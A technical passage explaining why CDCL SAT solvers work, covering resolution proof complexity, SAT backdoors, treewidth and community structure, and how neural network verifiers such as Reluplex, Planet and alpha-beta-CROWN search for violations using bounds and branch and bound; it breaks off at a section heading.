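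CDCL, in contrast, can reuse its learned clauses. Suppose a proof consists of 30 lemmas, and each after the first uses the previous one twice. A general resolution proof derives each lemma once, but the same proof written as a tree derives the first lemma 2²⁹ times, or more than 500 million. Sometimes a different tree-like proof is short, but for some formulas every tree-like proof is exponentially longer than the shortest general one.

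CDCL's learned clauses make up a resolution proof, so the solver can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof requires, whatever rules it uses for decisions and restarts. Mull, Fremont and Seshia note in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) that variable elimination doesn't change this, since it only adds clauses derived by resolution.

### Four pigeons in three holes

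The best-known formulas without short resolution proofs claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. For four pigeons and three holes, let pᵢⱼ be true if pigeon i is in hole j. This gives 12 variables and 22 clauses:

- four clauses such as (p₁₁ or p₁₂ or p₁₃), which require every pigeon to have a hole;
- eighteen clauses such as (not p₁₁ or not p₂₁), which stop two pigeons from sharing one.

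Suppose a CDCL solver puts pigeon 1 in hole 1 and then pigeon 2 in hole 2. Only hole 3 is left for pigeons 3 and 4, and from this conflict the solver learns the clause (not p₂₂ or p₃₁ or p₄₁). It jumps back to level 1, where propagation moves pigeon 2 to hole 3. Now only hole 2 is left for pigeons 3 and 4, and the solver learns "not p₁₁" from this second conflict.

A person would see that the pigeons are interchangeable, so no other pigeon can be in hole 1 either. The solver has learned this only for pigeon 1 and has to do similar work for the others. With four pigeons this is quick, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. His theorem holds whether or not P equals NP. *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* (Buss, 2018) points out that no method can therefore find resolution proofs quickly in general, because some of them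 are too long.

### Matching the best proof

CDCL derives clauses only from conflicts, so it might be unable to produce a short general resolution proof even when one exists. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2009), in *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts*, showed that this restriction is minor. If an unsatisfiable formula has a resolution proof with s clauses, a CDCL solver with restarts can refute it in time polynomial in s and the size of the formula. Earlier versions of this theorem needed a modified solver or an extra preprocessing step.

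The idea is to steer the solver through the proof one clause at a time. In the seven-clause formula, resolving c3 (not y or not z or w) with c4 (not y or not w) gives (not y or not z). To learn this clause, the solver can decide z = 1 and then y = 1. c3 then forces w = 1, which makes c4 false, and conflict analysis gives (not y or not z). The solver then restarts and makes the decisions needed to learn the next clause.

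The solver may learn a different clause from the one in the proof. But after enough attempts, it behaves as if it had the intended clause. Whenever all but one of that clause's literals are false, unit propagation makes the last one true. Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2014) call such a clause "absorbed" in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*. Once the solver has absorbed both "x" and "not x" for some variable x, unit propagation alone refutes the formula.

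The catch is that Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche assume ideal decisions. To make them, a solver would more or less have to know the proof already. Atserias and colleagues replaced them with completely random decisions and a restart after every conflict. Their theorem covers formulas that have a proof of width k, meaning that no clause in it has more than k literals. With n variables, the solver then proves unsatisfiability with probability at least 1/2 within a number of conflicts of order

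$$k^2 \ln(kn)\, n^{2k+1}$$

The power of n arises mainly because the solver depends on chance to pick the right decisions. To make progress on a clause with k literals, it has to pick the right k decisions, which happens with probability at least 1/(4nᵏ). A solver that always learns a clause made up of its decisions has a slightly better bound of 4m ln(4m) nᵏ conflicts, where m is the number of clauses in the proof. With 1,000 variables, 1,000 clauses in the proof and a width k of 3, that is about 3 × 10¹³ conflicts, which would take about a century at 10,000 conflicts a second.

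This is an upper bound, so the solver may do much better. Still, random decisions clearly don't explain why real solvers are fast. Both versions of the bound also assume that the solver keeps every learned clause, whereas real solvers delete most of them.

### Why no rule always finds a short proof

Unless P = NP, no decision rule can always lead the solver to a nearly shortest proof. This follows from a theorem in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019). Let r be the size of an unsatisfiable formula and s the length of its shortest resolution proof. The theorem states that if an algorithm can produce a resolution proof of every such formula in time polynomial in r + s, then P = NP. It applies to every algorithm, including CDCL.

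Their argument turns a 3-SAT formula F into a new formula G, which encodes, roughly, the statement that F has a resolution proof of a certain length. The variables of G describe this supposed proof, for example whether its 17th line contains the literal x.

If F is satisfiable, no such proof exists, and there is a short way to show it. We can check line by line that a satisfying assignment of F makes some literal true in every line of the supposed proof, but the last line is the empty clause, which has no literals. If F is unsatisfiable, G has either no resolution proof or only enormous ones. A program that always found nearly shortest proofs would therefore succeed quickly on G exactly when F is satisfiable, and so would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

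The gap between the two cases is huge. If G has size r, its shortest proof has fewer than $r^c$ clauses in the first case and more than $2^{r^{1/d}}$ in the second, where c can be as close to 1 and d as close to 2 as one likes. To prove this, Atserias and Müller needed a more complicated G than the one described here. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) keeps the simple version. G might then have a short proof in both cases, but a polynomial-time program can determine from the proof whether F is satisfiable.

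Tree-like proofs are easier to find. An algorithm by Beame and Pitassi finds them in quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial. But a tree-like proof may be exponentially longer than the shortest general one. CDCL uses a stronger kind of proof, and as a result nobody can guarantee that it will find a short one.

Satisfiable formulas are different because a solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution. Runs that find one early by luck partly explain why running times are heavy-tailed.

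All of this is consistent with solvers succeeding quickly on formulas from chip design. To explain that success, a property shared by these formulas would have to give them short proofs and help VSIDS and restarts find those proofs. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) sets two requirements for an explanation. The property should typically be present in industrial formulas and predict how long solvers take, and there should be a proof that formulas with the property are easy. The paper concludes that no property proposed so far meets both for a large share of industrial formulas.

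### Backdoors

The research on heavy tails had suggested that a few critical variables can determine the rest. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman formalized this idea as a backdoor, a set of variables that, once assigned values, leaves a problem that a fast method such as unit propagation can solve. A backdoor is strong if this works for every combination of values, and weak if at least one combination lets the method find a satisfying assignment.

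In the seven-clause formula, w is a weak backdoor by itself. Setting w = 1 forces y = 0, then x = 0, u = 1 and b = 0, which makes every clause true. Adding (x or v) and (x or not v) makes the formula unsatisfiable. The variable x is then a strong backdoor, because propagation finds a conflict for either value of x.

A solver that knew a strong backdoor of 20 variables could settle a formula of any size with about a million runs of propagation. Researchers found small backdoors in some structured formulas, and Mull and colleagues report that backdoor size correlates with CDCL performance. But the size of the smallest backdoor is hard to compute, which limited all these experiments. It is unclear whether the results hold for most large industrial formulas. Li and colleagues report that industrial formulas can have both small and large backdoors.

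A backdoor can also be a tiny part of the formula and still be too large to use. For example, a formula can describe a circuit that multiplies two 512-bit numbers, with the output fixed to a particular product. The 1,024 input bits are a strong backdoor because they determine the value of every gate. The simplest multiplier has more than 260,000 gates, so the backdoor contains less than 0.4% of the variables. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of input bits, far too many to try, and finding one that works means factoring the product.

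In the autumn of 2026, two papers presented new algorithms for finding backdoors. These algorithms only require the remaining formula to be close to a tree in shape, rather than solvable by propagation. A formula's graph has a point for every variable and every clause, and a line from each variable to each clause that contains it. If this graph has no cycles, it is called a forest, and the formula is solvable in linear time.

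Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, give an algorithm that finds a set of k variables for which every combination of values leaves a forest, or reports that there is no such set. It answers a question that had been open for more than a decade. Its running time is

$$2^{2^{O(k)}} \cdot |\varphi|$$

where |φ| is the size of the formula. So the time grows only linearly with the formula, but extremely fast with k. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the first factor would be about four billion for k = 5 and 2¹⁰²⁴ for k = 10. A substantially smaller factor would give an even faster algorithm for 3-SAT than the ones that refuted the exponential time hypothesis. For slightly more complicated shapes than forests, Bilyk and colleagues show that finding the smallest backdoor is probably infeasible even for small k.

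*Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* (Dreier, Ganian and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that looks for weak backdoors. For any fixed k, it runs in linear time, and if it finds a backdoor, it also gives a satisfying assignment. It works only on formulas that avoid a particular pattern, in which a long series of clauses is paired with a series of variables, and each clause contains all the variables paired with earlier clauses but not its own. Formulas with short clauses can't contain a long pattern of this kind, and a linear-time algorithm for them had existed since 2015. The new algorithm also handles many formulas with long clauses.

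These results have little bearing on real solvers so far. The linear running time includes a factor that depends on the backdoor size k, and for strong backdoors this factor is too large to be practical even at k = 10. CDCL doesn't run these algorithms, so they can't explain why it works.

### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To compute it, we cover the graph with overlapping groups of points and arrange the groups in a tree. Any two points joined by an edge must share a group, and the groups that contain a given point must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the smallest possible size of the largest group, minus one.

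Suppose we draw only the variables and connect two of them if they share a clause. The chain (x₁ or not x₂), (x₂ or not x₃), (x₃ or not x₄) then has treewidth 1, with the groups {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₃, x₄}. If all n variables are connected to each other, the treewidth is n − 1.

If a formula has small treewidth, a program can solve it by working through the tree from the leaves to the root. For each group of variables, it lists the combinations of values that can be extended to satisfy the part of the formula it has already processed. A group of 20 variables has about a million combinations, which a program can easily check, but a group of 100 has far too many. The number of groups matters much less, because the work grows only in proportion to it.

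CDCL can benefit from small treewidth without being designed to. Atserias and colleagues use their theorem to show that the random-decision solver needs only polynomial time on formulas of bounded treewidth. This gives treewidth the sort of mathematical guarantee that a good explanation needs.

Many industrial formulas don't fit this explanation, though, because they have a large treewidth and are still easy to solve. Li and colleagues report that treewidth alone doesn't correlate well with solving time. Bounded model checking can produce such formulas. The copies of the circuit form a chain, so adding steps need not increase the treewidth much, but a single copy can be very large. In the processor check that made Chaff famous, one copy had about 70,000 variables. If a group in the tree has to hold even a small part of one copy, its table of combinations is far too large.

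### Community structure

Engineers build large systems from modules with few connections between them, and the formulas might inherit this structure. In the graph of variables, a community is a set of variables with many connections inside it and few to the outside. For a given division into communities, the quality score is

$$Q = \sum_C \left(e_C - a_C^2\right)$$

where $e_C$ is the share of all connections that lie inside community C, and $a_C$ is the share of all ends of connections that are at C's variables. The second term corrects for the connections one would expect inside C by chance. The modularity of the formula is the highest Q that any division achieves. Ten equal communities with no connections between them give 10 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 0.9. If a tenth of the connections run between communities, Q falls to 0.8.

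Industrial formulas tend to have a modularity close to 1 and random formulas close to 0, and solvers tend to be faster when modularity is high. Communities are also fairly easy to find, at least approximately, unlike backdoors.

Mull and colleagues then showed that high modularity doesn't make SAT easy. We can add a new variable x to any formula, together with the clause (x or y or z) for every pair of old variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so they don't change whether the formula is satisfiable, but they connect every variable to every other. We can then make 100 copies of the result, each with its own variables. The copies are 100 communities with no connections between them, so the combined formula has modularity of at least 0.99, and it is as hard as the original.

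This example is artificial, and the pure literal rule would remove the added clauses at once. The example still proves that modularity alone doesn't guarantee an easy formula.

Their second result uses random formulas with communities, which other researchers had proposed as a realistic imitation of industrial formulas. A fixed share of the clauses lies inside communities, and the rest connect variables from different communities. If there are few enough communities, unsatisfiable formulas of this kind almost always require exponentially long resolution proofs, so CDCL is slow on them whatever decisions it makes. This condition is strict, because the number of communities has to grow more slowly than $n^{1/10}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. For a million variables, $n^{1/10}$ is only about 4, although the theorem allows any constant multiple.

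To see what happens with more communities, Mull and colleagues ran MiniSat on ten formulas of each size, with five clauses per variable and 90% of the clauses inside communities. The running time still rose exponentially as the communities grew, but the total size of the formula mattered much less. With about 270 variables per community, formulas with 165,000 variables (about 600 communities) took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000 variables (about 11 communities).

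Small communities may therefore help more than high modularity. If the size of the communities grows only logarithmically with n, then for large n at least one community is almost certainly unsatisfiable by itself, so a short proof of unsatisfiability exists.

Modularity could also help a lot without making the running time polynomial. Mull and colleagues give the example of cutting the running time from $2^{n^{1/2}}$ to $2^{n^{1/4}}$ steps. For 10,000 variables, this would reduce 2¹⁰⁰ steps to about a thousand. They doubt this is the whole explanation, given how large industrial formulas are.

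Li and colleagues refined the idea by splitting each community into smaller ones until no further split improved the modularity. They tested 10,869 formulas from competitions and generators with the solver MapleSAT. A program using measurements of this hierarchy sorted formulas into five categories, including verification and cryptography, with about 99% accuracy. Another program predicted the solving time with an R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. Formulas took longer to solve if their smallest communities were large or if communities split into many parts at once.

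These are the strongest correlations of the three approaches, but recognising where a formula comes from doesn't explain why it is easy. The test set also contained random and handmade formulas, so part of the correlation may come from those being harder than verification formulas.

The hierarchy also has some theoretical support. Proofs that a formula is hard for resolution often rely on an "expander", a graph in which every set of at most half the points has many connections to the rest. Limiting three of the measurements limits how large an expander the formula can contain. This excludes some known hard examples with high modularity, but nobody has proved that the remaining formulas are easy. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that any small set of measurements will separate all easy formulas from all hard ones.

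*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*, a 2020 book chapter by Ganesh and Vardi, is about the same gap between theory and practice. No theory yet predicts which formulas will be easy, so people find out by running a solver.

### Formulas that remain hard

Even a formula with fewer than 100 variables can be too hard for every current algorithm, according to *Satisfiability Solving*, a University of Waterloo course handout.

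Some formulas are hard only because resolution is a poor method for them. For example, four pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only three holes, because the pigeons need at least four places and the holes provide at most three. Cutting planes, a proof system that uses linear inequalities instead of clauses, can express this counting argument directly. *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Nordström, 2015) reviews cutting planes alongside resolution. Adding clauses that rule out symmetric copies, as Satsuma does, also helps.

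Parity formulas are similar. Suppose exactly one of x and y is true, exactly one of y and z, and exactly one of x and z. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the sums x + y, y + z and x + z are all 1, so their total is 3. But the total includes each variable twice, so it must be even. Adding equations in this way solves even large systems of parity constraints in polynomial time. However, if the equations of a large system overlap like the connections in an expander graph, every resolution proof is exponentially long. A solver can avoid this if it detects the parity constraints and treats them as equations.

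Random formulas don't have an obvious shortcut of this kind. Unsatisfiable ones with a fixed number of clauses per variable almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. This is one reason CDCL's success on industrial formulas never carried over to random ones.

Cryptographic formulas are designed to be hard. For example, a researcher can encode a hash function as a circuit, fix the output and use a solver to look for an input that produces it. Such formulas usually have a solution, so lower bounds like Haken's don't apply. Buss lists them, along with factoring, as satisfiable formulas that researchers expect to be hard for every search method, not just resolution.

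Multipliers are also hard to verify in ordinary chip design. An engineer may want to check that two multiplier circuits with different layouts always give the same product. The circuits may share few internal signals, in which case the solver may have no useful intermediate facts to learn, and the proof has to deal with the arithmetic as a whole. Verification tools therefore often treat a multiplier's gates as polynomials and check them with algebra, leaving other parts of the chip to a SAT solver.

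## Neural network verification as a search problem

Multipliers are awkward for SAT solvers because they do arithmetic, and a neural network does little else. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU network this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with 0. If h lists the outputs of one layer, the next layer computes

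$$z = Wh + b, \qquad h' = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

where the matrix W contains the weights and b the constants. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU.

A verification query consists of a network, a region of allowed inputs and a forbidden region of outputs, with both regions usually described by linear inequalities. The verifier must determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. As in the circuit check, "satisfiable" means there is a bug, and "unsatisfiable" means the network behaves correctly on all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

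The most common query concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if changing each coordinate of x by at most δ never changes the network's label. For example, if the network correctly labels an image of a 3, changing each pixel by at most δ cannot make it label the image a 4.

Other queries come from control systems such as ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers explored replacing its two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and five possible advisories. One query is whether a network can ever output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead.

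### From a formula to a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that such queries are NP-complete by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

If all three literals are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. The network adds the results for all m clauses, and the query is whether the sum can reach m.

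But the inputs are real numbers, so the query could cheat. If every input is 1/2, every literal is 1/2 too, each clause gets a total of 1.5, and the sum is m whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The network therefore needs extra neurons to force each input towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this doesn't work, because every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. They replaced it with

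$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

which is the distance between x and 1/2. For x between 0 and 1, it equals 1/2 only at the two ends. (Katz and colleagues also repaired this part of their proof, in a journal version.)

The corrected proof can be adapted to a single hidden layer, a result already reflected in the title of the work's conference version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). For n variables, the network sums the n distances and subtracts ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) for every clause. The distances sum to at most n/2 and the subtracted terms are never negative, so the output is n/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal. A separate construction, with more layers, needs only one negative value, one positive value and zero for all its weights and constants.

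The other half of the proof, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used a violating input as the certificate for a "satisfiable" answer. But a real number can take any number of digits to write down, and they didn't show that a short violating input always exists. Sälzer and Lange closed the gap with a different certificate, which also explains how verifiers search.

### Phases as Boolean variables

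A ReLU neuron with total input z is either active, with z ≥ 0 and output z, or inactive, with z < 0 and output 0. If we fix which of these two phases every neuron is in, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and all the conditions, including those on z, are linear inequalities. Linear programming can then determine in polynomial time whether a violating input exists.

So a list of phases is a short certificate. If a violating input exists, then one exists with reasonably few digits, because linear programs have such solutions. All the difficulty comes from choosing the phases, and Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

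Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

which is just the absolute value of x. Two neurons have four combinations of phases. Both can't be inactive, since x and −x can't both be negative. If we write p₁ and p₂ for "the first neuron is active" and "the second neuron is active", this is the clause (p₁ or p₂).

A SAT solver receives its clauses in a file, but a neural network verifier has to derive some clauses from the network's weights by arithmetic because the query does not include them.

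### DPLL(T), Reluplex and Planet

The standard SMT solver design for such mixtures of logic and arithmetic is called DPLL(T), where T stands for the "theory", here linear arithmetic. A SAT solver treats each arithmetic statement as a variable and assigns it true or false. A theory solver then checks whether the statements can all have their assigned values at once. If not, the SAT solver has a conflict and must try a different assignment.

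For a ReLU network, the SAT solver proposes which neurons are active and which are inactive, and a linear solver tests the proposal. Writing each ReLU as an OR of its two cases lets one use an existing SMT solver, but with n neurons this may produce 2ⁿ linear problems. Katz and colleagues report that this exponential growth also happens in practice. Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

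Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, postpones the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts with values that break some constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its total and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the activation function would give for that total.

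Suppose we want an x between 0 and 1 for which the absolute value network gives a y of at least 0.5. All values start at 0:

1. y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The two neurons' outputs must add up to y, so it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's total is still 0, which contradicts its output, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5.
4. The total equals x, so x becomes 0.5, and the second neuron's total becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

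The query is satisfiable, and Reluplex solved it without having to split on any neuron's phase. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also repeatedly tightens the limits on the variables, which often settles a neuron's phase without a split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

Katz and colleagues first gave eight simple queries to several solvers, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat two each, and Z3 and CVC4 none. All eight were satisfiable, so this test didn't show how well Reluplex could prove that a network is safe. On harder queries, Reluplex proved many properties, but slowly. It proved one property, about distant and slow aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.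 The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer splits than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of phases for 300 neurons.

The size of the input region affects verification time as much as the size of the network does. For one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01, 221 seconds with δ = 0.025, and 14,560 seconds with δ = 0.1. In a larger region, more neurons can be in either phase.

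Planet, a tool from the same year, is closer to the textbook version of DPLL(T). In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) modified MiniSat to choose the neurons' phases and used a linear solver to test them. Before MiniSat makes a decision, the linear solver checks whether the phases chosen so far are still possible, so Planet can abandon a branch long before it has chosen every phase. Neurons whose phases are undecided aren't linear, so Planet replaces each with linear inequalities that allow slightly more outputs than the neuron can produce.

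This replacement seems to have mattered more than the SAT solver. On 500 queries about colliding vehicles, Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical. When Ehlers added Planet's inequalities to their input, Yices improved but was still slower than Planet, while Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases. Gurobi is a commercial program and far more optimised than the linear solver Planet used, so this isn't a fair test of the two search methods. It does show that good inequalities can make a solver that wasn't designed for neural networks competitive with Planet.

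Planet soon reached its limits too. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Planet proved in under two minutes that changing the inner pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8% couldn't make the network read it as a 4. With changes of up to 12%, it had no answer after four hours.

### Intervals, splits and lines

Suppose we want to prove that the absolute value network never outputs more than 1. The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. To get a neuron's upper limit, it uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. Here x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and the computed limits for y are 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.

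Splitting on the first neuron solves the problem:

- If it is active, x lies between 0 and 1. Then −x is at most 0, so the second neuron outputs 0, and y = x is at most 1.
- If it is inactive, x lies between −1 and 0. The first neuron outputs 0, and y = −x is at most 1.

Intervals failed before the split because they treat the two neurons as independent, although they can't both output 1. We can also preserve this connection without splitting, by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

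$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

The line passes through the correct values at z = l and z = u and lies above the ReLU in between. For l = −1 and u = 1, it is (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

The x cancels, and the property is proved with no split at all.

The line and the bounds ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. Planet uses these three bounds. The line is furthest from the true value at z = 0, where the error is −ul/(u − l). This error is 0.5 for limits of −1 and 1, but only about 0.09 for limits of −0.1 and 1. Tighter limits on a neuron give a tighter triangle, which tightens the limits on later neurons.

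The advantage of linear bounds over interval bounds grows with network depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) saved memory by using intervals instead of lines for some of the intermediate bounds of two digit-recognition networks. The output bounds moved by at most 6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, but by almost 800 in one with six layers, where they were still correct but probably useless.

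### Branch and bound

In larger networks, the errors of the lines add up too, and a verifier has to combine bounds with splitting. Most modern verifiers use a method called branch and bound:

1. Start a list of cases that contains only the original query.
2. Take a case from the list and compute limits on the output. If they rule out a violation, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, look for an actual violating input. If there is one, answer "satisfiable".
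4. If there isn't one, choose a neuron that could still be in either phase, and add two cases to the list, one for each phase.
5. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, answer "unsatisfiable".

This is close to DPLL, with phase choices as decisions and bounds in place of unit propagation. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call the list of phases chosen in a case its "decision trail". *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes Planet's linear inequalities as a bounding method that gives a tighter approximation than Reluplex's.

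A verifier can also split the input region, for instance by cutting the range of one input in half. This works well for a network with five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, but poorly for images, where halving the range of one pixel out of thousands changes very little.

The choice of neuron in step 4 affects the number of cases. One common rule estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. A more careful rule takes the few best candidates, computes the bounds after each split, and picks the one that improves them most. The look-ahead solvers in cube-and-conquer choose variables in much the same way.

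*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the search may not end with the right answer, even though there are only finitely many phases to fix. Some combinations of phases cannot occur for any input, but a simple bounding method may not detect this. It then reports a possible violation in a case that contains no inputs, even when no neurons are left to split. Xu and colleagues used a linear solver to settle such cases.

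### How alpha-beta-CROWN computes its bounds

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN took first place. The verifier, named after its main components, does most of its computation without a linear solver.

CROWN computes a bound by working backwards from the output. To prove a property, it needs a lower limit for some function f of the output, such as f = 1 − y in the example. It first writes f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It then replaces each ReLU that could be in either phase with a line, using a line below the ReLU if its weight is positive and the line above it if its weight is negative. That gives a weighted sum of the totals z, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this layer by layer ends with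 a linear function of the input:

$$f(x) \ge a \cdot x + c$$

If each input can differ by at most ε from a central value x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is a·x₀ + c − ε Σ|aᵢ|. If this value is positive, the property is proved. The lines depend on each neuron's limits l and u, which the verifier can compute in the same way by treating that neuron as the output.

**Alpha** refers to the slopes of the lower lines. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, so the verifier can choose any slope in that range. In the example, the lines give y ≥ α₁x − α₂x. The smallest value of the right side over the allowed x is −|α₁ − α₂|, which is therefore a lower limit for y. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a limit of −1, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. The verifier improves the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step adjustment like the one used to train neural networks. It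 can stop at any time, because every choice of slopes gives a correct limit.

**Beta** makes the splits count. Suppose the verifier is working on the case where the first neuron is active, so x ≥ 0. CROWN's last step still allows every x from −1 to 1, so it finds only that the second neuron's total, −x, is at most 1. But since x isn't negative, adding βx for some β ≥ 0 can't make the total smaller:

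$$-x \le -x + \beta x = (\beta - 1)\,x$$

Over the range from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at most |β − 1|. Choosing β = 1 makes this 0, so the second neuron always outputs 0 in this case. In a real network, each split neuron has its own β, and gradient ascent adjusts them all along with the slopes. Again, every β ≥ 0 gives a correct limit.

The same trick exposes impossible cases. Suppose another neuron has the total −x − 0.5, and the verifier has made it active as well. Then x would have to be at least 0 and at most −0.5. Subtracting β times each total from f can only lower it, yet the result is

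$$f - \beta x - \beta(-x - 0.5) = f + 0.5\,\beta$$

The verifier can make this lower limit arbitrarily high by raising β, which shows that the case contains no inputs. Branch and bound is therefore complete without a separate linear solver.

In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that with fixed limits on the inner neurons, the best α and β give exactly the same bound as a linear program with the triangle inequalities. The method can get a tighter bound by improving those limits at the same time. Its main advantage is speed. Linear solvers are hard to run on graphics processors, while CROWN consists mostly of matrix multiplications and can process many cases in one pass. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands at once.

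Wang and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on three image classifiers. These are the averages for one of the networks over 100 queries, with a limit of one hour each:

| Bounds | Choice of neuron | Time | Cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | estimate | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Alpha only | estimate | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Alpha and beta | estimate | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
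| Alpha and beta | tests the best few | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The number of cases per second rises from less than one in the first row to more than 2,000 in the third. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures came from other researchers' reports and partly from different hardware, but a factor of about 5,000 would still be large after a sizable correction. The last row shows that choosing neurons more carefully still helps, even when each case takes so little time.

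Later versions added techniques including inequalities that involve several neurons, splits for functions other than ReLU, and a method that removes parts of a case already known to be safe. The verifier also uses a conventional optimiser for small networks.

Memory has become a bottleneck. In principle, each inner neuron needs its own slopes for all the neurons before it. With five hidden layers of 1,000 undecided neurons, that makes 20 million slopes per case. Wang and colleagues share slopes among the neurons of a layer, which reduces the number to 20,000 per case, but a large batch contains thousands of cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the network's weights between two graphics processors and found that the slopes, not the weights, took up most of the memory during branch and bound.

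### The price of a propagation step

After each decision, Planet passes the new limits through the network to see whether they settle the phases of other neurons, a step Ehlers compares to unit propagation. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, which is far less than a call to the linear solver takes but far more than unit propagation usually needs. Chaff, for example, had to visit only about four clauses per assignment in a processor check with a million variables.

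An ACAS Xu network is tiny by comparison, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Computing one output limit with CROWN takes about 13,000 multiplications, because the calculation passes through every layer. Recomputing the upper and lower limits of all the hidden neurons takes about 2.6 million. Improving the slopes by gradient ascent repeats much of this work several times.

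In return, each step can rule out more. Unit propagation draws each conclusion from a single clause, whereas a bound adds up small contributions from the whole network, so it can rule out a case while most neurons are still undecided. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Reluplex typically went no more than 20 to 70 splits deep, although there were 300 neurons to split.

Watched literals don't carry over in any obvious way, because watching two values isn't enough. For example, a neuron that adds up 100 values between 0 and 1 and subtracts 60 has a total of at most 40, so it could be active. If 40 of the values become 0, the total can no longer be positive. A verifier could detect this, but it would have to watch 61 of the values instead of two.

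Even that wouldn't be enough, because limits also shrink gradually. If the upper limit of each of the 100 values falls from 1 to 0.6, the neuron's total can't exceed 0, although none of the values is fixed. A neuron whose phase remains open can't be ignored either, because every change in its limits changes the line that replaces it and the bounds on everything after it.

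## SAT techniques inside neural network verifiers

Propagation takes much longer in a verifier than in a SAT solver, so avoiding a repeated failure should save more time. Clause learning is therefore an obvious technique to borrow, and several groups have built it into verifiers. Others have tried restarts, preprocessing and proof certificates.

### Conflict clauses over phases

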